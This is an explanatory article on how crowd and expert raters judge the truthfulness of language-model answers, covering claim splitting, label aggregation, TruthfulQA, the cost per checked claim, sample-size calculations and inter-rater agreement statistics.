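# The Cost and Subjectivity of Using Crowd-Sourced Human Feedback to Evaluate Truthfulness

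## What raters are asked to do when they judge truth

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of those answers contain false statements. To find out how many, developers and researchers pay people, called raters, to read and judge the answers. Many raters are crowd workers recruited through an open online marketplace such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk. They usually have no training in the subject of the answers, whereas expert raters are hired because they know the subject or have learned fact-checking.

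The most familiar use of raters' verdicts is to score a model by the share of its sampled answers that they mark as true. Researchers also need human verdicts to build and test automated checkers, which are language models, usually with web search, that label statements in place of a person. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two raters labelled statements from model answers without seeing the labels from automatic tools. Where the two raters agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from a tool called VeriScore but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels, which suggests that its "supported" labels are considerably more reliable.

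Developers also use human verdicts to train models. OpenAI, for instance, made InstructGPT by further training GPT-3 on human preferences. A rater's mistake can do more harm in training than in a score, because the developer adjusts the model towards the mistake.

### Preference, truth and support

Much of the feedback that developers collect for training consists of preference judgements, in which a rater sees two or more answers to the same question and picks the best one overall, without judging truth separately. For a factuality label, the rater judges a single statement, usually as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Accuracy is only one of the things that affect a preference, so a rater may well choose a clear, well-organised answer with a wrong date over a clumsy one with the right date. The developer then learns which answer the rater preferred, but nothing about the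 date.

Researchers measuring false content mostly ask raters about it directly. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of "hallucination", the field's loose term for content that a model makes up. Raters sorted text into categories, such as hallucinated or not, in 28 of these evaluations, while only five used pairwise comparison. The survey covers published research, not the preference data that companies gather for training.

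The word "supported" is ambiguous, because a text can be supported by its source document or by knowledge of the world. In most of the evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues read, raters compared the model's text with the document the model had worked from. Raters checked the text against knowledge of the world in only seven papers, and the basis for the verdict was unclear in 11. This is partly because 31 of the evaluations concerned summaries, which are naturally judged against the original document. But a high score for faithfulness guarantees little about truth, and the reverse also holds. A summary can be false because it faithfully repeats a mistaken newspaper article, or true but unfaithful because it adds a correct fact from elsewhere.

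In practice this distinction is less sharp, because a rater who judges truth about the world also has to rely on sources. The raters for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gave separate verdicts based on evidence from the web and evidence from Wikipedia. The same claim can pass on the web evidence and remain undecided on the Wikipedia evidence. A factuality label therefore describes how well a particular body of evidence supports a claim, and it is only as good a guide to the truth as that evidence allows.

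### From an answer to a set of labels

An invented answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower might read: "The tower opened in 1889 and was the tallest structure in the world until 1950. Gustave Eiffel privately disliked its colour." The opening date is right, but the second date is wrong because the Chrysler Building in New York overtook the tower around 1930. For this example, we assume that no surviving document records what Eiffel privately thought of the colour.

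A single mark for the whole answer would hide these differences, so researchers often have raters judge individual claims. A claim is one statement from an answer that a person can check on its own. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, for example, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected 170 answers from eleven language models to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three raters from a professional provider then checked the claims, at a cost of several dollars each.

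A language model split each answer into claims. It cut each sentence into single statements, replaced pronouns with names, restored missing times and comparisons, and revised each statement until it was concrete enough to verify. The invented answer yields three claims, and "its colour" becomes "the colour of the Eiffel Tower". The real answers yielded 11.3 claims on average and as many as 24.

**Finding evidence.** When raters search separately, each rater's verdict depends on the pages they happen to find. Niwa and colleagues showed all three raters the same pages for each claim, up to ten, using a search query written by a language model. The pages had to come from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, news organisations and listed companies. The list excluded two fact-checking sites because their articles might simply give raters a verdict.

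The rater reads the question, the full answer and the pages, then chooses a label and records the passage that decided it. In the tower example, the rater should label the opening date "supported", the record until 1950 "refuted" and the colour "not enough information". The rater should label a remark that the tower is beautiful "unevaluable", because it is an opinion.

The hard cases are claims that the evidence only partly covers. Under the instructions for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a claim counts as supported only when the evidence supports all of it, including names and numbers. If the pages cover only half the claim, or contradict each other, the rater answers "cannot tell". The guidelines for *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, also warn that lists may be incomplete. For example, a film's absence from an actor's filmography does not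 prove that the actor wasn't in the film. The same guidelines tell raters to avoid claims with vague words such as "many" or "popular", which leave too much room for opinion.

**Combining the labels.** The simplest rule is a majority vote, which picks the label that most raters gave. Niwa and colleagues used it only when some raters chose "supported" and others chose "refuted". Otherwise, either of those labels took precedence over "not enough information", because they reasoned that a rater who chose one could point to a passage to justify it. The table applies both rules to the invented answer, assuming that only one rater notices the passage about the Chrysler Building.

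| Claim | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority vote | Evidence takes precedence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1889 | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Tallest until 1950 | Refuted | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information | Refuted |
| Eiffel disliked the colour | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information | Not enough information |

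A majority vote misses the false claim. The alternative lets one careful rater correct two hurried ones, but it also lets one rater who misreads a page overrule two who read it properly. The result is the gold label, which researchers treat as correct when they later score a model or another rater. As a check, two further raters relabelled 50 of the Japanese claims, and all the labels matched on 94% of them. However, these raters received the passage that the original raters had relied on, so the check tested how raters read evidence but not how they search for it.

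Of the 1,913 claims in the finished set, 48.6% were supported, 13.1% were refuted and 29.2% were undecided for lack of information. The rest could not be evaluated. The undecided share is large enough that how researchers count it can change a model's score. For example, the tower answer scores one out of two if the researcher drops the claim about the colour, and one out of three if the researcher counts that claim against the model.

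### Why truth is harder to rate than style

A rater can tell from the answer alone whether it is fluent, polite or well organised, but has to look elsewhere for evidence that it is true, and finding that evidence is most of the work. Niwa and colleagues offered their raters 10,011 different web pages, and the raters cited 667 of them, about one in fifteen. Only two claims had no page from an acceptable domain, so almost all of the many "not enough information" verdicts came from raters who had pages to consult and still could not decide whether the claim was true.

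The wording does not help raters spot an error either. The sentence about the Eiffel Tower reads as well with 1950 as with 1930, so a rater who does not already know the date has no reason to question it.

Answers can also mix false claims with true ones. In the Japanese set, about one in five of the claims that raters could settle was false. One answer wrongly stated that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, then correctly gave 119 as the number to dial. A rater who recognises the number may judge the whole answer true. The error concerns what the user asked about, but a score that weights every claim equally counts it the same as an error in a minor detail. For this reason, Niwa and colleagues had raters mark the importance of each claim. Only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and these were false about as often as the supplementary ones.

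Finally, a correct label can go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, give the example of a 2023 test set whose gold label for the world's most populous country is China. A model that correctly answers "India" loses a point. Of the questions behind the Japanese set, 46% have answers that can change, for instance when a company revises its policy or a regulator makes a decision. Niwa and colleagues therefore attached a date to every label. The date makes the verdict well defined, but someone still has to keep the label current.

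### TruthfulQA, an early test

Many of these choices were already present in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark whose scores are now out of date. It contains 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans suspected that models would pick up such errors from their training text. Such questions are also difficult for raters, because a rater who shares the misconception will see no reason to check the answer.

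The standard was literal truth about the real world. A statement that holds only within a belief system, such as a claim about the character of people born under Libra, counted as false. An answer was truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model that always answered "no comment" would have received a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore rated separately whether each answer was informative.

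They did the rating themselves, without crowd workers and without knowing which model had written an answer. The rater picked one of 13 descriptive labels, each with a preset score. "Mostly true" was worth 0.9 and "mixed true/false" 0.1, and any answer scoring 0.5 or more counted as truthful. About 80% of the answers closely matched a reference answer that already had a source, and another 19% or so were tautologies, contradictions or nonsense that no source could settle. The rater had to search for evidence on only the remaining 1% or so. Most of the checking had been done when the benchmark was written, which works for a fixed list of questions but not for whatever users happen to ask.

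The best model, a version of GPT-3 instructed to be careful, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, scored 94%. When answers had to be informative as well as true, the scores fell to 21% for the model and 87% for the person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones from the same family, which was consistent with the suspicion that larger models are better at reproducing popular errors.

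Because human rating was expensive, Lin and colleagues also trained a smaller GPT-3 model, called GPT-judge, to stand in for human raters. Its training data contained about 22,000 examples, each with a question, an answer and a label of true or false. Some 15,500 of the answers came from models and were labeled by humans; the rest were the reference answers. To test GPT-judge, they left one family of models out of its training data and compared its labels for that family's answers with their own. They report 90 to 96% agreement, although their full results include lower figures, down to 80% for answers in the style of a blog post. GPT-judge was less reliable on long, qualified or indirect answers. For instance, it labeled as false a person's correct explanation of weightlessness on the International Space Station. Every test question had also appeared in its training data, so the test did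 not measure its accuracy on new questions. Lin and colleagues kept human evaluation as the standard.

Newer models have since closed most of the gap. In a 2025 post, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the benchmark's creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human performance. The most capable models now tended to score highest, reversing the 2021 pattern. The creators also stressed that the benchmark covers a narrow part of truthfulness.

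A flaw in the multiple-choice version, which many researchers use because it needs no raters, prompted the post. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) had shown that simple rules could in theory pick the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The creators responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. Models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that they had not been exploiting the flaw much. But the new version also contains clues to the right answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used surface features such as length and, above all, the number of negations to sort its answers into correct and incorrect with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Some of that is legitimate, since the right reply to a misconception is often "no". They still call TruthfulQA the de facto benchmark in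 its field, and they offer a trimmed set of 476 question pairs.

None of this applies to the original format, in which a model writes its own answer and a rater judges it. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), which extends the benchmark beyond English, found that a model judge's verdicts match human judgement more closely than multiple-choice scores do. Faulty reference answers affect every format, and *HalluLens* (2025) warns that some are wrong or out of date. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a fifth of the questions have answers that depend on the date, and that by July 2025 the stored answers to 37% of those, or roughly 60 of the 817 questions, were outdated. The estimate is rough because a program looked up the current answers, and a manual check found about one in ten of its results inaccurate.

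## What it costs to check a claim

Research projects that publish their costs have paid from about ten cents to $7.50 to have people check a single claim. The price depends mainly on how much evidence each rater reads, how many raters judge the claim and what an hour of their time costs. Projects also divide answers into claims of different sizes, so their prices can't be compared without conversion.

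### Published prices

Checking is cheapest when the topic is narrow and a single source can settle most questions. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, for short biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT cut each biography into short facts, and raters merged or split the ones it had cut badly. Other raters then marked each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. A system's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%.

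The raters who judged the facts were freelancers who listed fact-checking as their expertise, had passed a two-hour test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. Each task contained all three biographies of one person, which saved time, presumably because the rater had already read the relevant page. The work cost $4 an answer, or about 12 cents for each of the 34 facts in an average answer. At those wages, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or less than half a minute per fact. Checking 6,500 answers from 13 more models would still have cost $26,000, and Min and colleagues used an automated checker for those.

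They saved money by assigning 90% of the answers one rater each. For the other 10%, two raters gave the same label to 96% of the facts from InstructGPT, 90% of those from ChatGPT and 88% of those from PerplexityAI. Most of the disagreements were about interpretation. For example, the actor Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, and the raters differed on whether that made him "a producer". But about a fifth of the disagreements were mistakes by a rater, and the answers with only one rater had no second rater to catch such mistakes.

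Chiang and Lee (2024) used much the same arrangement in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* for biographies of people who share a name, and paid $2 a paragraph. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Mechanical Turk workers compared statements with a provided text. Three workers judged each of 400 items, and the total cost was $572, including two small pilots.

Checking against the open web or the research literature takes far longer. Niwa and colleagues paid a Japanese provider $14,632 to label the claims about social media rumours. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) did the rating in-house and published times but no price. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) hired PhD students to check long AI-written research reports in their own specialties. The work took more than 400 hours at about $30 an hour, so at least $12,000, and a single hard claim could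 take hours.

The table compares these records. The prices per claim and the time for Min and colleagues are converted from the published figures.

| Project | Year | Evidence | Raters per claim | Time | Published price | Price per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 2023 | English Wikipedia | One (two for 10% of answers) | 10–16 minutes an answer | $4 an answer | $0.12 |
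| Wang and colleagues | 2023 | Five supplied passages, then own search | Two, sometimes three | 15–30 minutes an answer | None | Unknown |
| Chiang and Lee | 2024 | Supplied Wikipedia pages | One (two for 10% of answers) | 3–5 minutes a paragraph | $2 a paragraph | $0.10 |
| *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* | 2024 | One supplied text | Three | A few hours for the whole batch | $572 for 400 items | $1.43 |
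| Niwa and colleagues | 2026 | Up to ten supplied web pages | Three | 3 minutes a label | $14,632 for 1,952 claims | $7.50 |
| Huang and colleagues | 2026 | Research literature | One expert | Over 400 hours in total | About $30 an hour | Unknown |

The claims behind the last column differ in size. Min and colleagues' biographies contain roughly one fact for every four words. One sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia's television career produced eight facts, including that a programme called ASAP is a TV show. Wang and colleagues have about one claim for every ten words. A price per answer avoids this problem, though answers differ in length too. At 11.3 claims per answer, the Japanese project paid about $85 per answer, which is about 21 times what Min and colleagues paid, compared with more than 60 times as much per claim.

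Three differences explain most of that gap, and multiplied together they give roughly the observed ratio. The Japanese project used three raters where Min and colleagues mostly used one. Each label took three minutes instead of about 20 seconds, or eight to nine times as long. An hour of rating also cost about $50 instead of about $20, though the $50 is what the provider charged, and the raters presumably earned less.

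### Where the time goes

The 5,856 labels in the Japanese project took 294 hours. For each label, the rater went through the supplied web pages in a fixed order until one had enough evidence to judge the claim, then recorded the verdict and the passage that supported it. If the claim was false, the rater also marked the smallest piece of text that would have to change to make it true.

Niwa and colleagues report only the average time and do not divide it between reading and recording. Their stopping rule suggests that claims labelled "not enough information" were slow to check. A rater who found a clear passage on the first page could stop there, but one who chose that label had to look through every page, and there were more than nine on average. Since 29% of the claims ended with that label, a good part of the money probably went on searches that did not settle the claim.

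Three minutes is also low for this kind of work, because the raters did not have to search for the pages themselves. Niwa and colleagues left out PDF files because reading dozens of pages would have taken too long, so raters could not check a claim against a government report available only as a PDF. They had used a pilot, in which three raters verified 219 answers, to find out which kinds of website the raters needed.

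After the three raters had finished, fixed rules combined their labels into a single factuality label for 98% of the claims, and two more people discussed the rest. The published cost table doesn't list these discussions, the later relabelling check, the pilot or the researchers' own time, so a finished gold label probably cost more than $7.50.

Wang and colleagues' timings give a rough idea of how much time the preparation saves. In an early trial without special software, one rater needed about an hour and a half for a 120-word answer and more than four hours for a 400-word one. Finding evidence took the most time. They then built a tool that split the answers into claims and fetched five passages for each claim, and the time fell to between 15 and 30 minutes for answers of 50 to 150 words. With about seven claims per answer, that is two to four minutes per claim, close to the Japanese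 figure, even though these raters also had to correct the false claims. For a third of the claims worth checking, the raters still had to search by hand because the passages the tool found were not enough.

The trial also showed that the task needs skilled raters. Finding a reliable source for an obscure fact, such as the most popular brand of bottled water in Israel, requires knowing how to search and which pages to reject. Long answers require patience and careful reading. A rater with no background in a subject such as genetics or astronomy may not find valid evidence at all. To guarantee quality, Wang and colleagues used ten in-house raters instead of crowd workers. They ranged from master's students to professors, and all were familiar with fact-checking.

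Two of them labelled each answer separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed. A third joined them for the judgements about evidence, and they discarded cases they still could not resolve. Labelling the 94 answers in the finished set would have taken between 47 and 94 hours, before any discussion. Wang and colleagues did not report giving the same answers to crowd workers, so their choice is based on what they learned about the task, not on a measured difference in quality.

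### A formula for the cost

The cost of a rating project is roughly:

cost = answers × claims per answer × raters per claim × (minutes per label × pay per minute + overhead per label)

Overhead is everything a project pays for besides the rater's time, such as platform fees, recruitment, training and quality checks. For the Japanese project, the part in brackets, which is pay plus overhead for one rater to check one claim, came to $2.50. The 170 answers had about 11.5 claims each before duplicates and unreadable claims were removed. With three raters per claim, the total comes to about $14,600. The contract price does not separate pay from overhead. If the raters had earned $20 an hour, three minutes of work would have cost $1, leaving $1.50 for overhead.

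Because the terms multiply, going from three raters to one cuts the cost by two thirds. Splitting answers into smaller claims, such as Min and colleagues' facts, raises the cost less than one might expect because each claim takes less time to check.

Extra raters are useful only if they can judge the claim. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a PhD-level rater who worked on one branch of language-model research was slower and less accurate on a report about a neighbouring branch. Second raters from slightly different specialties often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving the labels. Paying a second rater would have doubled the cost of each label and added very little information.

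Some projects use almost no human labelling. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of model answers with a label for each claim, used language models to do the labelling for about $50 in total, because human labels take too much time and money and relying on them would have made the dataset harder to extend. People labelled only a sample of 100 answers to check the automatic labels.

### How many claims a comparison needs

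The number of answers is the term that developers can choose most freely, and a small number is enough to show a large difference between models. Small differences are another matter. Suppose that 5% of an old model's claims are false and 4% of a new model's are, and that a developer wants to establish that the new model is better. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power. In other words, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none, and should detect the real difference 80% of the time. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of claims needed from each model:

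n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution, for the chosen significance level and power. The middle bracket measures how much the two error rates vary by chance. The gap between the models is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of claims needed.

Checking 6,700 claims from each of two models costs about $100,000 at $7.50 a claim, and requires about 600 answers from each model. Wang and colleagues say developers generally check fewer than 100 examples while they are still working on a system, and sometimes only 10, to save money. Samples that small cannot reliably show a difference of one percentage point.

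The calculation assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of biographies, and they suspect this is partly because early errors lead to later ones. Chiang and Lee showed that a biography can also switch to someone else with the same name, which makes a run of claims wrong about the original person. The eleventh claim from such an answer adds less information than the first claim from a new one.

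Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of claims per answer and ρ is the correlation between two claims from the same answer. With 11.3 claims per answer and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is about 2. The developer then needs about 13,700 claims from each model, and the bill for two models rises to about $205,000. The correlation of 0.1 is assumed for this example, and a developer would have to estimate the real correlation from a pilot.

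Correlation also affects how researchers should analyse labels they already have. When Niwa and colleagues compared automated checkers on their claims, they tested significance by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole questions, which kept all the claims about each question together. Their 1,738 usable claims covered only 85 questions, so treating every claim as independent could have made chance differences look real.

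The developer can reduce this number by having both models answer the same questions and comparing them question by question, which partly cancels out differences in difficulty. Taking fewer claims from each answer and using more answers also helps, although raters then spend more time reading for each label.

### Why errors get more expensive to find

As models improve, raters spend more of their time confirming true claims. The Japanese project spent $14,632 and found 250 false claims, or about $59 for each. At the same price per claim checked, finding each one would have cost about $150 if only 5% of the claims had been false, and about $750 if only 1% had been.

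Comparing models also becomes more expensive as they improve, if what matters is the proportional reduction in errors. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 4% removes a fifth of the errors, as does cutting it from 1% to 0.8%. But detecting the 1% to 0.8% change takes about 35,000 independent claims per model, or $525,000 for two models.

Researchers who mainly want examples of errors can look where errors are likely. Wang and colleagues started with 1,136 answers and kept 94. They chose most of these with an automatic score, favouring answers that seemed largely false, and 61 of the 94 contained a factual error. Huang and colleagues likewise had their experts concentrate on important and risky claims. This reduces the work of finding each error, but the share of false claims in such a sample is no longer an estimate of how often the model is wrong.

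### Price and accuracy

These prices don't measure whether the labels were right. The PhD students in Huang and colleagues' study were well paid, worked in their own specialties and knew that their full pay depended on passing a hidden test. Working without help, they still correctly labeled only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts from PerplexityAI that their raters had marked as not supported and found that three were mislabeled. In a separate check of 30 unsupported facts from ChatGPT about little-known people, three had support elsewhere on the web, so relying on Wikipedia saved money but left some true statements marked as unsupported.

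Wrong labels also change how many claims a project has to pay to have checked. Suppose the raters miss a fifth of the false claims and wrongly reject 2% of the true ones. The models with error rates of 5% and 4% would then have measured error rates of 5.9% and about 5.1%. Both are too high, because true claims are so common that wrongly rejecting 2% of them adds more errors than the raters miss. The gap between the models is also narrower, and the developer now needs about 13,400 independent claims from each model instead of 6,700. The extra labels would make the difference detectable again, but both measured error rates would still be too high.

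## How often raters agree, and why they differ

Most projects have two or more raters judge the same claims and count how often their labels match. They cannot count the raters' mistakes directly, because nobody knows the right labels in advance. Frequent mismatches mean that the raters are making mistakes or that the claims have more than one reasonable reading.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It makes raters look better than they are when one label is far more common than the others. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 claims, each calls 95 of them true, and they give the same label to 92. The numbers can only work out like this:

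| | Rater B: true | Rater B: false |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: true | 91 | 4 |
| Rater A: false | 4 | 1 |

Each rater marked five claims as false, but only one claim is on both lists. Although the raters agree 92% of the time, a developer who wanted to correct the model's errors would get a mostly different list from each of them.

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement two raters would reach if they handed out labels at random in the same proportions. In this example, both would say "true" for 0.95 × 0.95 of the claims and "false" for 0.05 × 0.05:

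chance agreement = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both raters had called half the claims true, chance agreement would have been only 50%, and the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa does a similar job for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle missing labels and numerical scales. This suits crowd work, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out, because crowd workers often judge different numbers of items. The formula is:

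alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha has the same reference points as kappa, and it also comes to about 0.16 for the table above.

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) advise researchers to use these statistics instead of raw agreement. But a low value can also mislead when the items hardly differ. For *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two raters scored machine-written explanations of German fact-checks from 0 to 10. On coherence, alpha was slightly below zero, although 92% of the paired scores were within one point. Almost all the explanations had similar scores, so even small differences between the raters looked large by comparison.

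Some researchers use a statistic that is less sensitive to some labels being much more common than others, such as Gwet's AC2. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports an AC2 of at least 0.93 on every criterion for two raters who scored a model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. On one criterion, the raters gave exactly the same score only 64% of the time, but the version of AC2 used gives partial credit for scores that are close. Because the choice of statistic can make agreement look much higher or lower, readers need to see raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure and how common each label was.

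With factuality labels, a low kappa often reflects a real problem, because the rare label is "false", which is usually the one the developer cares about. In the example above, the raters gave that label ten times in total but agreed on it for only one claim.

### Agreement on model answers

Four studies suggest how widely agreement between raters varies. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) had two raters label model outputs for three sets of short-answer questions. *VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced the automatic tool of that name, had three raters judge 50 claims using the same search results.

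Raters of Chiang and Lee's biographies of people who share a name first had to decide how many different people each paragraph appeared to describe. They then linked each person to one Wikipedia page and checked all the facts about that person against that page only. The share of facts that pass this check is the D-FActScore, a stricter form of Min and colleagues' score. The agreement figures come from the ten paragraphs per model that two raters labelled.

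For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) took 560 claims from answers that a GPT-4o system had written about news stories. Four freelancers, chosen with a screening test of 42 claims, each checked every claim against nine or ten articles, and one of the researchers labelled all the claims separately.

| Study | Material | Raters | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
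| *Consistency Is the Key* | Short answers, three question sets | Two | 88%, 91%, 96% | Kappa 0.76, 0.78, 0.91 |
| *VERISCORE* | Claims with supplied search results | Three | 82% (all three raters) | Fleiss' kappa 0.73 |
| Chiang and Lee | Biographies by Llama, Tulu and ChatGPT | Two | 74.4%, 85.3%, 84.2% | – |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | Claims checked against long articles | Five | – | Alpha 0.49 |

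Agreement was highest for short answers and lowest when raters had to find the evidence in long articles. The studies also differ in their labels, raters and subjects, so the amount of reading probably explains only part of the difference in agreement.

Chiang and Lee call their agreement rates "quite high", but they did not correct them for chance. The raters found 78% of Llama's facts supported in the full set of 100 paragraphs. If the two raters used "supported" equally often in the ten shared paragraphs, chance alone would give roughly 66% agreement, and the observed 74.4% would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.25. For ChatGPT, the same calculation puts chance agreement at 85%, slightly above the observed figure. That would mean the raters agreed on none of its errors, which is hard to believe, so the ten paragraphs were probably not typical of the rest. A paragraph contains about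 21 facts, so if two raters link one biography to different people, they can disagree on up to a tenth of the sample.

Other projects also use small samples to decide how many raters to pay for. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two raters agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, and the researchers judged this good enough to use one rater per claim from then on. With so few claims, the underlying agreement rate could plausibly be from 76% to 94%.

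### What published evaluations leave out

Of the 64 human evaluations of hallucination that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 27 did not report how well raters agreed. They classed agreement as high in 20 of the other 37, medium in 15 and low in only two. They suspect that researchers who find low agreement tend not to report it, partly because reviewers may hold it against the paper. If so, the published figures overstate how well raters usually agree.

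The surveyed studies also defined hallucination differently. Some treated it as a single phenomenon, others divided it into several types, and five gave no definition. One medical study counted missing as well as incorrect information, if it could lead to errors in treatment. Another told raters to give gibberish the same mark as a false statement. A rater who followed the instructions correctly could therefore label the same text differently in two studies.

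Readers often cannot check for such differences, because 18 of the evaluations came without guidelines and only six gave raters examples. Eleven did not state the number of raters, and 19 did not mention the qualifications they needed. Only eight supplied all ten details that Schmidtová and colleagues looked for. Their own survey has a similar gap. Each paper had only one reader, and they did not measure agreement among themselves, although two of them later rechecked the entries.

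### Why raters differ

Vague wording is one of the most common reasons raters disagree. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (2021), Thorne, Glockner and colleagues had crowd workers turn yes-or-no questions from a search engine into claims and check them against Wikipedia. Glockner and colleagues published a later version of this dataset in 2024 as AmbiFC (ambiguous fact-checking). One claim is that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. According to Wikipedia, the difference is that the sweet kind contains sweet basil. A rater who thinks of the recipe will probably label the claim "refuted", while one who thinks of how spicy the sausage is may well label it "supported".

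Raters can also disagree because they use different sources. A page about the United Kingdom would support the claim that the legal drinking age is 18, while a page about the United States would refute it. For 15% of the claims in Thorne and colleagues' data, one section of Wikipedia supported the claim and another refuted it, mostly because the answer depended on the place or time.

Even with the same sources, some raters search more thoroughly than others. Thorne and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for the introductions of Wikipedia pages, but only 0.36 for whole pages. They attribute the difference to the later sections, where relevant information is sparser and harder to find. The raters spent a median of 23 seconds on each paragraph. Metropolitansky and Larson also found that their raters sometimes missed relevant evidence in the articles. When Niwa and colleagues gave raters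 the right passage, the labels for their claims matched 94% of the time, partly because the raters didn't have to search for evidence.

Some facts change, such as which country has the largest population, so whether a claim is true can depend on when a rater checks it. Metropolitansky and Larson told their raters to consider whether publication dates could explain a contradiction between two articles before labelling the evidence as conflicting. They did not let raters settle a conflict by choosing the source that seemed more trustworthy.

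Some differences arise before anyone checks a fact, when people divide the answer into claims. For *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), two people independently split three German administrative documents into single facts. Their lists still varied widely after several rounds of work on the guidelines, partly because they divided sentences with "and" or "if" differently. This can change a model's score even if the raters agree on every fact. *VERISCORE* gives the example of an older tool that extracted four claims about Longwood House, Napoleon's home on Saint Helena: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If a rater accepts all but the last, the sentence scores 75%, but it would score zero if it were judged as a single claim.

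Finally, raters differ on when to label a claim "not enough information." Wang and colleagues note that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a page contradicts a claim or merely fails to mention it, and they required raters to have evidence of a clearly opposite fact before rejecting a claim. In *LLMpedia* (2026), a human expert and a machine judge agreed least often on refuted claims, for the same reason.

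In about five out of six disagreements in Thorne and colleagues' data, one rater thought the evidence settled the claim and the other didn't. There were 20,366 disagreements between "supported" and "neutral" and 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral", but only 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted".

### Error or information?

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting labels. One approach is to assume that every claim has one right label and treat disagreement as rater error. Conflicts are then usually resolved by a majority vote, a discussion between the raters, or a further rater who breaks ties, or the most disputed items are dropped. This is practical because developers who score a model usually want one label per claim. Evidence that raters miss passages and misapply instructions also supports this approach.

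The alternative is to treat disagreement as information about the claim. Schmidtová and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect ambiguous or difficult material, especially if the raters were properly trained and checked. Thorne and colleagues' quality checks support this. They reviewed more than 12,000 pieces of work and found guideline breaches in 3.2% of them, although they more often checked raters who made more errors. Such breaches are far too rare to explain a kappa of 0.36, so most of the disagreement must have come from difficult searches and real differences in interpretation.

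Kraus and Kroll think the right way to handle disagreement depends on the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one correct answer, so any disagreement is noise, their term for variation that hides the true label. Judging whether a remark is sexist draws on a rater's own experience and beliefs, so they want researchers to keep the disagreement as a signal. Other tasks fall in between, where guidelines can define the task well but still leave some room for reasonable disagreement.

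Checking facts is more like counting names than judging sexism. A rater's beliefs don't affect when the Eiffel Tower opened, so if two raters label a claim about that date differently, at least one of them has made a mistake or lacks evidence. The same is true of most claims that name a particular person, place and time in words everyone understands the same way. When raters disagree about these claims, it makes sense to find and correct the error.

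The drinking-age claim is different because both labels are correct, each for a different country. A majority vote would only show which country more raters had in mind. The sausage claim also has two reasonable readings, and raters can't choose between them by searching further. Here the developer can see from the disagreement that the model's statement was unclear, which a single label would not show.

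A project can often remove such ambiguity by rewriting the claim, for instance by adding "in the United Kingdom". The raters can then agree, but they are judging a clearer statement than the one the user read. If the original answer never named a country, a user in the United States could still be misled.

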